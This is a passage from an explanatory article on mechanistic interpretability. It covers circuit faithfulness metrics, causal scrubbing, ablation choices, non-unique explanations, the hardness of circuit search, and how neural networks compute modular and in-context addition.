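A hypothetical model with five heads shows why one score isn't enough. Heads $a_1$ and $a_2$ form a chain that adds 2.6 to the logit difference, but only if both are working. Heads $b_1$ and $b_2$ form a second chain with the same effect, but the two chains together still add only 2.6. A fifth head, $c$, adds 0.4 by itself. The MLP layers, which are never ablated, add 1.0, so the full model's logit difference is 4.0.

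| Circuit | $F(C)$ | Share of full model | Share above baseline | Worst incompleteness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 1.0 | 25% | 0% | 3.0 |
| $a_1, a_2$ | 3.6 | 90% | 87% | 3.0 |
| $a_1, a_2, b_1, b_2$ | 3.6 | 90% | 87% | 0.4 |
| All five | 4.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The first chain alone gets 90% of the full model's score, but it omits the second chain, which still works without $a_1$. Removing $a_1$ from both the circuit and the model therefore lowers the circuit's score to 1.0 while the model's stays at 4.0. Adding the second chain to the circuit leaves faithfulness unchanged but reduces the worst gap to 0.4. Testing minimality also requires removing heads in combination. Removing only $a_1$ from the four-head circuit changes nothing, but once we have removed $b_1$, removing $a_1$ lowers the score by 2.6. A sixth head that did nothing would score zero for every choice of $K$.

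The two percentage columns correspond to two conventions in the literature. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit fell short of the full model by 0.46 out of 3.56, which means it recovered 87%. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first subtract the score of an empty circuit:

$$f(C) = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

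In the invented model, a circuit with no heads scores 25% under the first convention and 0% under the second. Definitions of completeness also vary, and the one Arora and colleagues used covers only the case $K = C$.

Testing every $K$ for 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random sets and whole classes of heads produced only small gaps. A search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the gap as large as possible reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. So with some sets of heads removed, the circuit behaves very differently from the model. A simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so the extra heads did not clearly improve faithfulness. Tests with random sets showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but both circuits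 did about equally badly when the search looked for the largest gap.

Their minimality result is also modest, since some of the heads that passed changed the logit difference by little more than 1%. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied statistical tests to six published circuits and found that two could lose 20% of their connections with little effect on how well they approximated the model.

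### Causal scrubbing

None of these scores tests what the parts do. Swapping the labels on two heads in the diagram would leave all three scores unchanged. *Causal Scrubbing*, from the non-profit AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a test that also covers the labels.

A researcher begins by writing the explanation as a small program and matching each step to a part of the model. Suppose the input is a list of three numbers. The hypothesis is that part A checks whether the first number is above 3, part B checks whether the second is, part D uses their results to determine whether at least one check succeeded, and nothing else affects the output.

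If the hypothesis is right, many activations are interchangeable. While the model runs on (5, 6, 7), we can give A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. We can't do this for B, because 6 is above 3 and 0 isn't. D can take its activation from (8, 0, 4), because at least one check succeeds on each list. A part that the hypothesis leaves out can take its activation from any input.

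Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis allows in a single run. It starts at the output and works backwards. For each part that matters, it picks a random input that gives the same result at that step, then repeats the procedure for the parts that feed into it. If the hypothesis is right, the model should still predict about as well with the swaps as without them.

Redwood Research replaces activations with ones from real inputs because using zeros or averages can give misleading results. Suppose a part always outputs either 1 or −1. Its average output is 0, which later parts never received from it in training, so any drop in performance after mean ablation could come from the unfamiliar value and not from the missing information.

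The usual score is the share of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original model's loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss with its answers shuffled among the inputs.

The Redwood team applied the test to an explanation it had already worked out by hand for a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. In that explanation, three heads send the decisive information to the output. Two check that the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of opening and closing ones. The third checks that no parenthesis closes before its partner opens. The string "())(" passes the check made by the first two heads but fails the third head's check.

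The broad claims held up well, recovering 88–93% of the loss. The final experiment recovered 72% but left the model with a loss of 1.22. About 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of only 0.573. The score can still be 72% because 0% represents a confident model giving answers that belong to other strings, and confident mistakes raise the loss far above that program's. The researchers defended the result by pointing out that the swaps leave the model just as confident as before, so its mistakes still add heavily to the loss. Even so, a percentage of loss recovered means little unless the reader knows what 0% represents.

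Passing the test doesn't prove a hypothesis right either. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test checks only which inputs are interchangeable at each part of the model, and that some wrong hypotheses will pass. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* points out that the test can't distinguish between two hypotheses with the same inputs and outputs. If the hypothesis is only "this part sorts the list", for example, the test can't show which sorting method the model uses. One reply was that a researcher can break the sorting method into steps and match each step to a different part of the model, so that a hypothesis with the wrong method would fail.

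### Scores that change with the type of ablation

A circuit's score depends heavily on the choice of ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the Mary and John circuit and identified six choices a researcher must make, such as what value to substitute and at which token positions. Seven earlier studies had used seven different combinations of these choices. The original combination gave a score of 87%, but others gave scores below 0% or above 100%.

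One choice is whether to ablate heads or connections. Ablating a head replaces its output for every later part of the model, while ablating a connection replaces it for a single receiver. Ablating connections gave much higher scores. When Miller and colleagues did this at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. This is awkward because that method is the closest match to what Wang's team proposed. A score above 100% means that the parts outside the circuit, on balance, pushed the model away from the right answer, so a full explanation should presumably include some of them.

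The score even depends on whether we average across sentences before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.4. If we average first and then divide, the circuit recovers 3.4/4.1, or 83%. If we divide first, the two sentences score 75% and 400%, for an average of 238%. On the real data, a few sentences had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. The scores also varied widely among ordinary sentences, so a circuit that matches the model on average may match it poorly on many of the sentences it is meant to explain.

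Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because different ablations test different claims. Miller and colleagues showed this on a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position, the program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Setting its activation to zero destroys that information and breaks the program, so the connection counts as part of the circuit under that test. It doesn't count if the test is to swap in an activation from another input, because the swap changes nothing.

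Both answers are correct, the first for a task in which the positions are given and the second for a task that includes working them out. But this difference doesn't justify every discrepancy. The Mary and John circuit scored higher on sentences that begin with the names in one order than in the other, and its score rose as the researchers averaged over more examples. Neither the order of the names nor the number of examples seems to be something anyone meant to test.

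### Parts that compensate

Ablation also changes what the remaining parts do, as the backup name movers showed. When they compensate for the missing part, researchers call it self-repair, or the Hydra effect. This makes the ablated part look less important than it is. Suppose a head contributes 2.0 to the logit difference, and the remaining parts contribute 1.5 more than usual when it is removed. Ablating the head then lowers the logit difference by only 0.5, a quarter of what the head contributes in the intact model.

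A fixed correction wouldn't solve the problem, because the amount of self-repair varies from input to input, according to work by Rushing and Nanda cited in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The cause of self-repair is also uncertain. Wang's team suspected dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off some activations, because a network trained this way performs better if it has backups.

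Because of self-repair, Hu and colleagues distinguish between showing that a part matters and showing what it does. The change after an ablation depends both on the part and on how the rest of the network responds to its absence. Ablating parts in combination can help separate these two effects. They give an example from mice, in which both halves of a brain region prepare an upcoming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one half, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, activity did not recover in time for the movement. Neither half was strictly necessary, and silencing only one at a time would not have shown how much the mouse depended on the pair. The completeness score is also based on removing combinations of heads, but there are too many combinations to try them all.

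### Circuits that fail on variants of the task

A single task name can cover several different computations. Rai and colleagues tested this with 32 variants of four tasks, including the Mary and John task and entity binding, in which a model reads "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to complete "Box D contains the". The variants differed in details such as the number of people in the sentence or which box the question was about. For pairs of variants, the researchers found a circuit for each and tried it on the other. They counted a transfer as a failure if the other variant's circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise could explain.

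| Task | Both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Across three models, only 43 of the 136 pairs transferred in both directions. The largest reported drop was in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A circuit for questions about the first of eight entities had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

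The headline result somewhat overstates the failure to transfer. If we count each direction separately, 172 of the 272 transfers succeeded, or 63%. Even a small shortfall counts as a failure if it exceeds the noise. When a circuit transfers in only one direction, the model may be using the same mechanism for both variants, with some extra parts for the harder one. In one comparison on sums, a circuit for three numbers also worked for two, but a circuit for two didn't work for three. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

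Searching for one circuit on all the variants together can hide the problem, because a circuit that combines separate mechanisms can still score well. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and one for entity binding scored 0.12 on addition. When Rai and colleagues searched on a mixture of the two tasks, they found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. Only 2% of its connections belonged to neither of the separate circuits, so it was mostly the two mechanisms combined.

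They then tried grouping examples by which connections mattered for each, without using task names. This put the two variants in different groups for all seven pairs that had failed in both directions. In four of those pairs, the circuits for the groups clearly divided up the variants. On the other pairs, the grouping was not consistently better than a random split, so it can't yet reliably show how many mechanisms a task involves.

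All of this makes the explanations longer. Each of these circuits keeps 5% of the model's connections. Llama has about a million connections at this level of detail, so one circuit has about 50,000. At the rate from the plurals example, where 5% of the nouns were exceptions, stating which connections are in the circuit takes about 290,000 bits, before explaining any of them. If different variants need different circuits, much of that information has to be stated again for each one.

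### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Two different explanations of the same behaviour can also both pass with perfect scores. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough to check nearly every possibility. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

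They first ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in those circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and kept every set of labels consistent with the activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

Then they worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another is to check whether either "A but not B" or "B but not A" is true. To test whether a group of neurons carries out a step, they replaced the group's activations with those from another input and changed the corresponding step of the algorithm to match. An algorithm passed if its output then matched the network's every time. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 different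 ways to match their steps to groups of neurons.

| | Hidden layers of 2 neurons | Hidden layers of 5 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits with labels (median) | 38 | 910,000 |
| Placements of algorithms (median) | 8 | 3,700 |

The counts rose steeply in larger networks. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid placement of an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

The count of 85 circuits is inflated because it treats two circuits as different even if one is just the other with a useless connection added. A minimality test would remove many of them. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss because they passed an intervention test of the kind researchers use on language models.

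XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few cases in which an explanation could be wrong. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of valid explanations fell, though it levelled off after about four gates. A language model learns a huge number of tasks, which may rule out many explanations, but it also has far more parts in which to find them. The problem persisted in a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Rai and colleagues cite some evidence from language models too, a 2026 study by Chen and others in which several circuits with few parts in common could support the same task.

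### How hard it is to find the best circuit

If many circuits pass, one might choose the smallest. Checking every subset of neurons is infeasible, since a network with 100 neurons has about $10^{30}$ subsets. A cleverer method might work on some networks, but *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proved that finding the smallest circuit is hard in general.

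In the simplest version of the problem, someone has a network made only of MLP layers, one input and a size limit, and wants a circuit within that limit that gives the same output as the full network on that input. This problem is NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed circuit by running it, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem falls into a class that is probably harder still, because even checking a proposed circuit may mean working through an enormous number of inputs.

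Making the network shallower doesn't remove the difficulty, and neither does accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest, under any of the five standards of closeness that Adolfi and colleagues considered. Similar results hold for finding the smallest set of neurons to ablate or patch to change an output.

Adolfi and colleagues define an easier goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the output on a given input and contains at least one neuron that is necessary for doing so. It is easier because you can find such a circuit by removing neurons one by one until the output changes. The last neuron removed is essential to the circuit that was left just before, but the other neurons in that circuit may not be useful. Automated methods like ACDC, which delete one connection at a time, are well suited to finding circuits of this kind. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains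 why such methods often produce interesting circuits that contain unnecessary parts or fail on new inputs.

These worst-case results show that any fast method must fail on some networks, but it may not fail on the networks people train, which might have a structure that makes the search easier. Many practical problems are NP-complete and still have programs that solve most real examples, and the simplest version of circuit search can be translated into a form that those programs accept. Adolfi and colleagues, however, think the experimental evidence so far counts against such a structure. The results concern the difficulty of finding a small circuit, so a model could still have a very short explanation that nobody can find. Anyone who claims to have found the smallest circuit in a large model needs evidence specific to that model, because the search method can't guarantee that the circuit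 is the smallest.

### Whether there has to be one right explanation

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that none of this matters much if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe a system in different terms but predict the same experimental results. On this view, any of the 85 circuits is good enough to predict the XOR network's output on familiar inputs. Control is more demanding, because someone who wants to change a behaviour by editing a neuron needs to know whether the model uses that neuron, and the circuits don't all contain the same ones.

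Benchmarks address a narrower problem, the confusion that arises when every paper uses its own ablation. MIB, a 2025 benchmark whose measure Rai and colleagues adopted, lets researchers compare methods on the same tasks under the same rules. But the ranking still depends on the benchmark's ablation, and a circuit that merges two mechanisms can score well, as the mixture of addition and entity binding did on MIB's measure.

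Others hope that stricter criteria will leave only one explanation. Choosing the simplest was not enough in the XOR experiments, because several explanations were equally simple. Méloux and colleagues see more promise in causal abstraction, a mathematical theory of when a simple algorithm counts as a faithful simplification of a more detailed system. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop it as a foundation for the field in *Causal Abstraction*. As Méloux and colleagues read it, the full theory requires an explanation to account for every state of the network and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out. These requirements would exclude many circuits that now pass, but showing that any circuit in a large model meets them would take much more work.

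Hu and colleagues suggest looking for what stays the same across training runs, tasks and model sizes. In some earlier studies, the algorithm stayed fairly consistent while the heads carrying it out changed. If that is common, researchers could make their explanations much shorter by reporting the algorithm and treating the list of heads as a detail of one model. They would still have to test rival algorithms in each model, since two different algorithms can fit equally well, as they do in the XOR network.

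## Explaining arithmetic in full

Arithmetic is useful for studying how long a complete explanation has to be, because people already know the rule and can measure the length of every alternative. The best-studied example is addition modulo 113. A model receives two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113, so 50 and 90 give 27. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, so researchers can check the model on all of them.

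### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons on 30% of these questions. It learned to answer nearly all the others, and the researchers worked out how it computed the answers.

The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and a sum that passes a full turn wraps around, leaving the remainder after division by 113. Each step of 1 covers $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and consecutive numbers need not be neighbors. Each whole number $k$ from 1 to 56 gives a different arrangement, and the network uses five of them at once: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Nanda and colleagues call these its key frequencies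 and found them with a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six frequencies had a noticeable size in the matrix that turns the input numbers into vectors, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five.

For each key frequency, the two numbers sit at the angles $\theta_a = w_k a$ and $\theta_b = w_k b$, and the network starts with the sine and cosine of each angle. It then combines them according to two school identities:

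$$\cos(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \cos\theta_a \cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

$$\sin(\theta_a + \theta_b) = \sin\theta_a \cos\theta_b + \cos\theta_a \sin\theta_b$$

These require multiplication, which attention heads can supply. Two of the four heads attend to $a$ and $b$ with weights that rise and fall as waves, and multiply those weights by values that are also waves. The MLP layer completes the combination. For each possible answer $c$, the output weights then apply a similar identity to get $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, and the network adds up the results:

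$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. A perfectly precise network would need only one frequency, but the margin would be tiny. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The other frequencies widen the gap between it and the right answer, as this calculation with equal weights shows.

| Error in $c$ | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
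|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 2.59, so the right one wins easily.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. With only five fitted coefficients, the formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. Removing any key frequency from the scores badly hurt performance, while removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a simple combination of waves at one frequency. When Nanda and colleagues replaced all 433 activations with those combinations, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy did not change.

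### What the formula saves

Each entry in the full table of answers takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits, so the table takes about 87,000 bits. The network has roughly 227,000 weights, which at 16 bits each come to 3.6 million bits. The weights therefore take about 40 times as many bits as the table to specify the answers.

The formula is far shorter than either. Picking five frequencies out of 56 takes about 22 bits, and five coefficients at 7 bits each take 35. If the formula itself takes 100 characters at 7 bits each, the total is about 760 bits, less than 1% of the table's size.

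"Add the numbers and take the remainder" is even shorter than the cosine formula and gives the same answers. The formula's extra bits describe what happens inside the network. A researcher can use that description, but not the arithmetic rule, to tell which frequencies to remove to break the network.

This explanation fully accounts for the network's answers, but not for its exact scores. To recover those, we would also need corrections for the 5% of variance that the formula misses. The formula saves about 2.2 of the 7 bits needed for each score, by the rough bell-curve estimate used earlier for neuron labels, so the corrections would take about 7 million bits, nearly twice as many as the weights take. Most of that detail seems to be noise, since Nanda and colleagues found that the formula's scores give a lower loss on the test questions than the network's own.

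### Grokking

The network did not find the formula straight away. It soon answered all its training questions correctly but did badly on new ones for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After about 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on new questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking. One researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday, according to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025).

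Because Nanda's team knew the formula, they could watch it develop during training. At each stage, they measured how well the network did with only the key frequencies, and how well it did on its training questions without them. If the network was relying on memorised answers, removing those few frequencies should have made little difference.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network was memorising and did not use the key frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, removing them hurt its performance more and more, even on questions it had already memorised, so it was switching to the formula. Its performance on new questions hardly changed during this time, because the memorised material was still interfering. That performance jumped during a final clean-up between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, when the memorised material disappeared.

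Weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking all the weights, seems to drive the change. The formula needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do, so once both work, weight decay favours the formula. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. When they had enough training data, their performance on training questions and new ones improved at the same time.

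The network replaced a table with a shorter formula. A table of the 3,831 training answers would take about 26,000 bits and would not cover the other 8,938 questions. The number of weights stays the same throughout, so only the description of what they do can get shorter. Beckmann and Queloz, citing DeMoss and others, report that estimates of a model's description length typically fall when it groks.

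### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies from different random seeds. All four used the same formula with three or four key frequencies, but the frequencies differed from copy to copy. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how such frequencies emerge through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features that happen to start with favourable weights outgrow the rest.

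A modest change to the architecture can change the algorithm a network learns. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59. They call the algorithm described above the "clock". When they fixed the attention to weight both numbers equally, regardless of their values, the heads could no longer multiply, and the network learned a different algorithm, which they call the "pizza".

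The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(E_a + E_b) = \cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

Here $E_a$ and $E_b$ are the positions of the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies on the line from the centre towards 2. The numbers 6 and 10 add up to 16, which is also 4 o'clock, and their midpoint lies on the same line but on the opposite side of the centre, towards 8. All pairs with the same sum share a line, so the network only has to identify the line and ignore the side. That takes absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute. The resulting score is

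$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the face, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The network gets around this by using several circles, since two numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. A pizza network answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

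Researchers can tell which algorithm a network uses from its scores but not from its answers, because both kinds of network can reach perfect accuracy. In a pizza network, the right answer's score depends on how far apart the two numbers are. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

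They then mixed normal and fixed attention in different proportions and found a sharp boundary between the two algorithms. More normal attention favoured the clock, and wider networks needed more of it before they switched from the pizza to the clock. Some networks seemed to use a clock on some circles and a pizza on others.

Most of the networks fitted neither description. By a fairly strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their numbers in circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Others arranged them along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. The most complete explanation in the field therefore applies to a minority of the networks in this experiment, even though the task can be stated in one line. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025)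 argues that a single algorithm underlies the different circuits at a more abstract level. If so, one short description could cover many networks, with an added explanation of how each one carries out the algorithm.

Even for the circular networks, part of the explanation was missing. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed that the layer doubles the angle, from $w(a+b)/2$ to $w(a+b)$, but they did so by running every input, which for this layer again amounts to a table of inputs and outputs.

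Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found a formula to replace it in pizza networks. Each neuron responds to a wave with its own offset, or phase, $\phi$, and its effect on the scores is another wave with a phase of almost exactly $2\phi$. The phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons' effects therefore approximates an integral:

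$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi)\big]\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The neurons together estimate the area under a curve by the school method of adding up thin rectangles, and each neuron is one rectangle. In the main network studied, their total differed from the exact integral by 3–5%. Once we know how the phases are arranged, we don't need a separate description of each neuron.

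Overall, the scores of this "pizza" network fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. Looking inside the layer also showed that most neurons carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency, which raises the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite, where the pizza method fails. Zhong and colleagues had noticed the extra circles but underestimated them, because they thought the circles played little part in the final predictions.

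### Explanations as proofs

Finding a gap like this took more than a year, even in a network small enough to run on every input. A test that automatically marks an explanation down for whatever it leaves out would help. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces one that turns an explanation into a mathematical proof that the model's accuracy is at least a certain value. The proof can use the explanation's account of the weights, but it must assume the worst case for anything the explanation doesn't cover.

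They tried it on 151 transformers, which they trained from different seeds to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is short. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. If the input is 60, 59, 59, 59, the 60 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 59s share the rest, so the model outputs the right answer by a small margin.

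The simplest proof runs the model on all 16.8 million inputs, which requires no understanding of how it works. A shorter one uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers each, it must also be right on the more varied inputs that combine them. Even shorter proofs use details of the explanation, for example by treating the head's preference for larger numbers as a single direction plus a small error. The team tried 102 strategies and measured each proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

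| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only the simpler inputs | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the details of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Simplify two parts and bound the errors crudely | 4 million | 0.0003% |

The first step makes the proof four million times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The next step makes the proof only 16 times shorter and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by another 25 points.

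Taking the worst case of each part of the model separately can weaken what a proof guarantees. Suppose one part contributes $y$ to a score and another contributes $-y$, for the same input $y$ between 0 and 10. The total is always 0. But a proof that treats the parts separately allows $y$ to be 0 in the first and 10 in the second, so it can guarantee only that the total is at least −10. Someone who knows that both parts depend on the same $y$ can combine them first and prove that the total is 0.

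Small errors are harder to handle when no such structure is known. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5, and 100 unexplained terms each raise or lower that lead by 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1, too little to change the answer. A proof can't assume that, so it has to allow for a total of 1.0 and can no longer guarantee the answer. The only way to restore the guarantee is to add up the actual terms, which makes the proof longer. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem when they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention. The guaranteed limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors fail to build up. If that is right, part of the length of a complete explanation will remain however well we understand the main algorithm. They suggest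 settling for guarantees about typical cases.

Among proofs of the same type, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models that the explanation fitted better. This supports using the method to grade explanations, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends it for assessing accuracy and simplicity together. The method also measures coverage, because the guarantee applies to the whole range of inputs. But the length of a proof is not the same as description length, since "Run every input" is only three words long but takes 140 trillion operations to check.

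Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their integral. They proved, without running every input, that the approximation error was at most 48–70%, depending on the frequency. The real error was 3–5%. A bound below 100% shows that the integral captures something about the layer. The gap between the bound and the real error reflects what they still can't explain, mainly why the uneven spacing of the rectangles adds so little error.

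### Addition inside a language model

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Nikankin and colleagues, concluded that language models add using a collection of narrow heuristics. According to the summary in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026), it identified small sets of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range. For 34 + 28, one neuron might favour answers between 60 and 70 while others favour answers ending in 2, and together they would point to 62. Explaining addition this way means listing the heuristics, so the explanation gets longer with each one.

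Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more orderly method in Llama-3.1-8B for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does not use a clock algorithm with 12 positions, which had seemed likely because earlier work showed that the model represents the months in a circle.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching the model's internal result for a month question into an ordinary sum, at the last token around layer 18. In more than 60% of cases the model then gave the predicted total, such as 14 for the August question, or that total plus 100. It never answered with a month. Patching from 6 + 8 into a month question made it answer "February". The circle of months does not reliably appear at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition, so inferring the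 algorithm from the circle alone would have given the wrong answer.

The model represents the total with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers. The long waves give the approximate total, and the short ones make it precise. A mistake of 1 barely changes a wave with period 100 (its cosine falls from 1 to 0.998), but it reverses a wave with period 2. When the researchers ablated the two neurons for period 2, the model shifted some probability to neighbouring answers. All six periods divide evenly into 100, so each wave has the same value at 14 and 114, which may explain the answers that were too high by 100.

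Only 28 of the 14,336 neurons in layer 18 account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Ablating them lowered accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%, while ablating all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The model also uses these 28 neurons to answer questions about months, weekdays and hours. Shilov and colleagues, some of whom also worked on this study, ranked neurons by a different method, and their top 40 for arithmetic prompts included between 61% and 93% of the neurons Feucht's team had found.

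These findings conflict with *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* less than its title suggests. A neuron that responds to even totals looks like a heuristic until someone studies it alongside the neurons for the other periods, when it looks like part of an algorithm. Over a limited range of numbers, a neuron with a long period could look like a range detector. The way the neurons fit together favours the algorithm. Those that respond with a given period also write to the directions for that period, and their combined output points to the correct angle. Nobody would predict that from a list of unrelated heuristics. But heuristics may well account for some of what the 28 neurons miss, and Beckmann and Queloz argue that general mechanisms and shallow heuristics coexist in the same model.

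The orderly account, which identifies the 28 neurons and gives each one a period, also takes only about 360 bits, while a table of the 10,000 sums Feucht and colleagues tested would take about 76,000. But the smaller figure leaves out the rest of the model, which the neurons need in order to add. The nine points of accuracy lost without the other neurons in the layer came mostly from sums of two large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods. They studied only one model, and they did not work out how its later layers turn 14 into February. Many of the model's mistakes seem to arise in that step. For example, when asked for the month twenty months after October, the model can reach the correct total of 30 and still name the wrong month.

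## Extending explanations to a whole language model

The 28 addition neurons account for part of one skill, in a model that also handles grammar, Python and football results. If every skill could be explained that briefly, a complete explanation would be long but manageable. In 2019 Lillicrap and Kording gave a general reason to expect explanations to be longer than that.

### Why a trained network may have no short description

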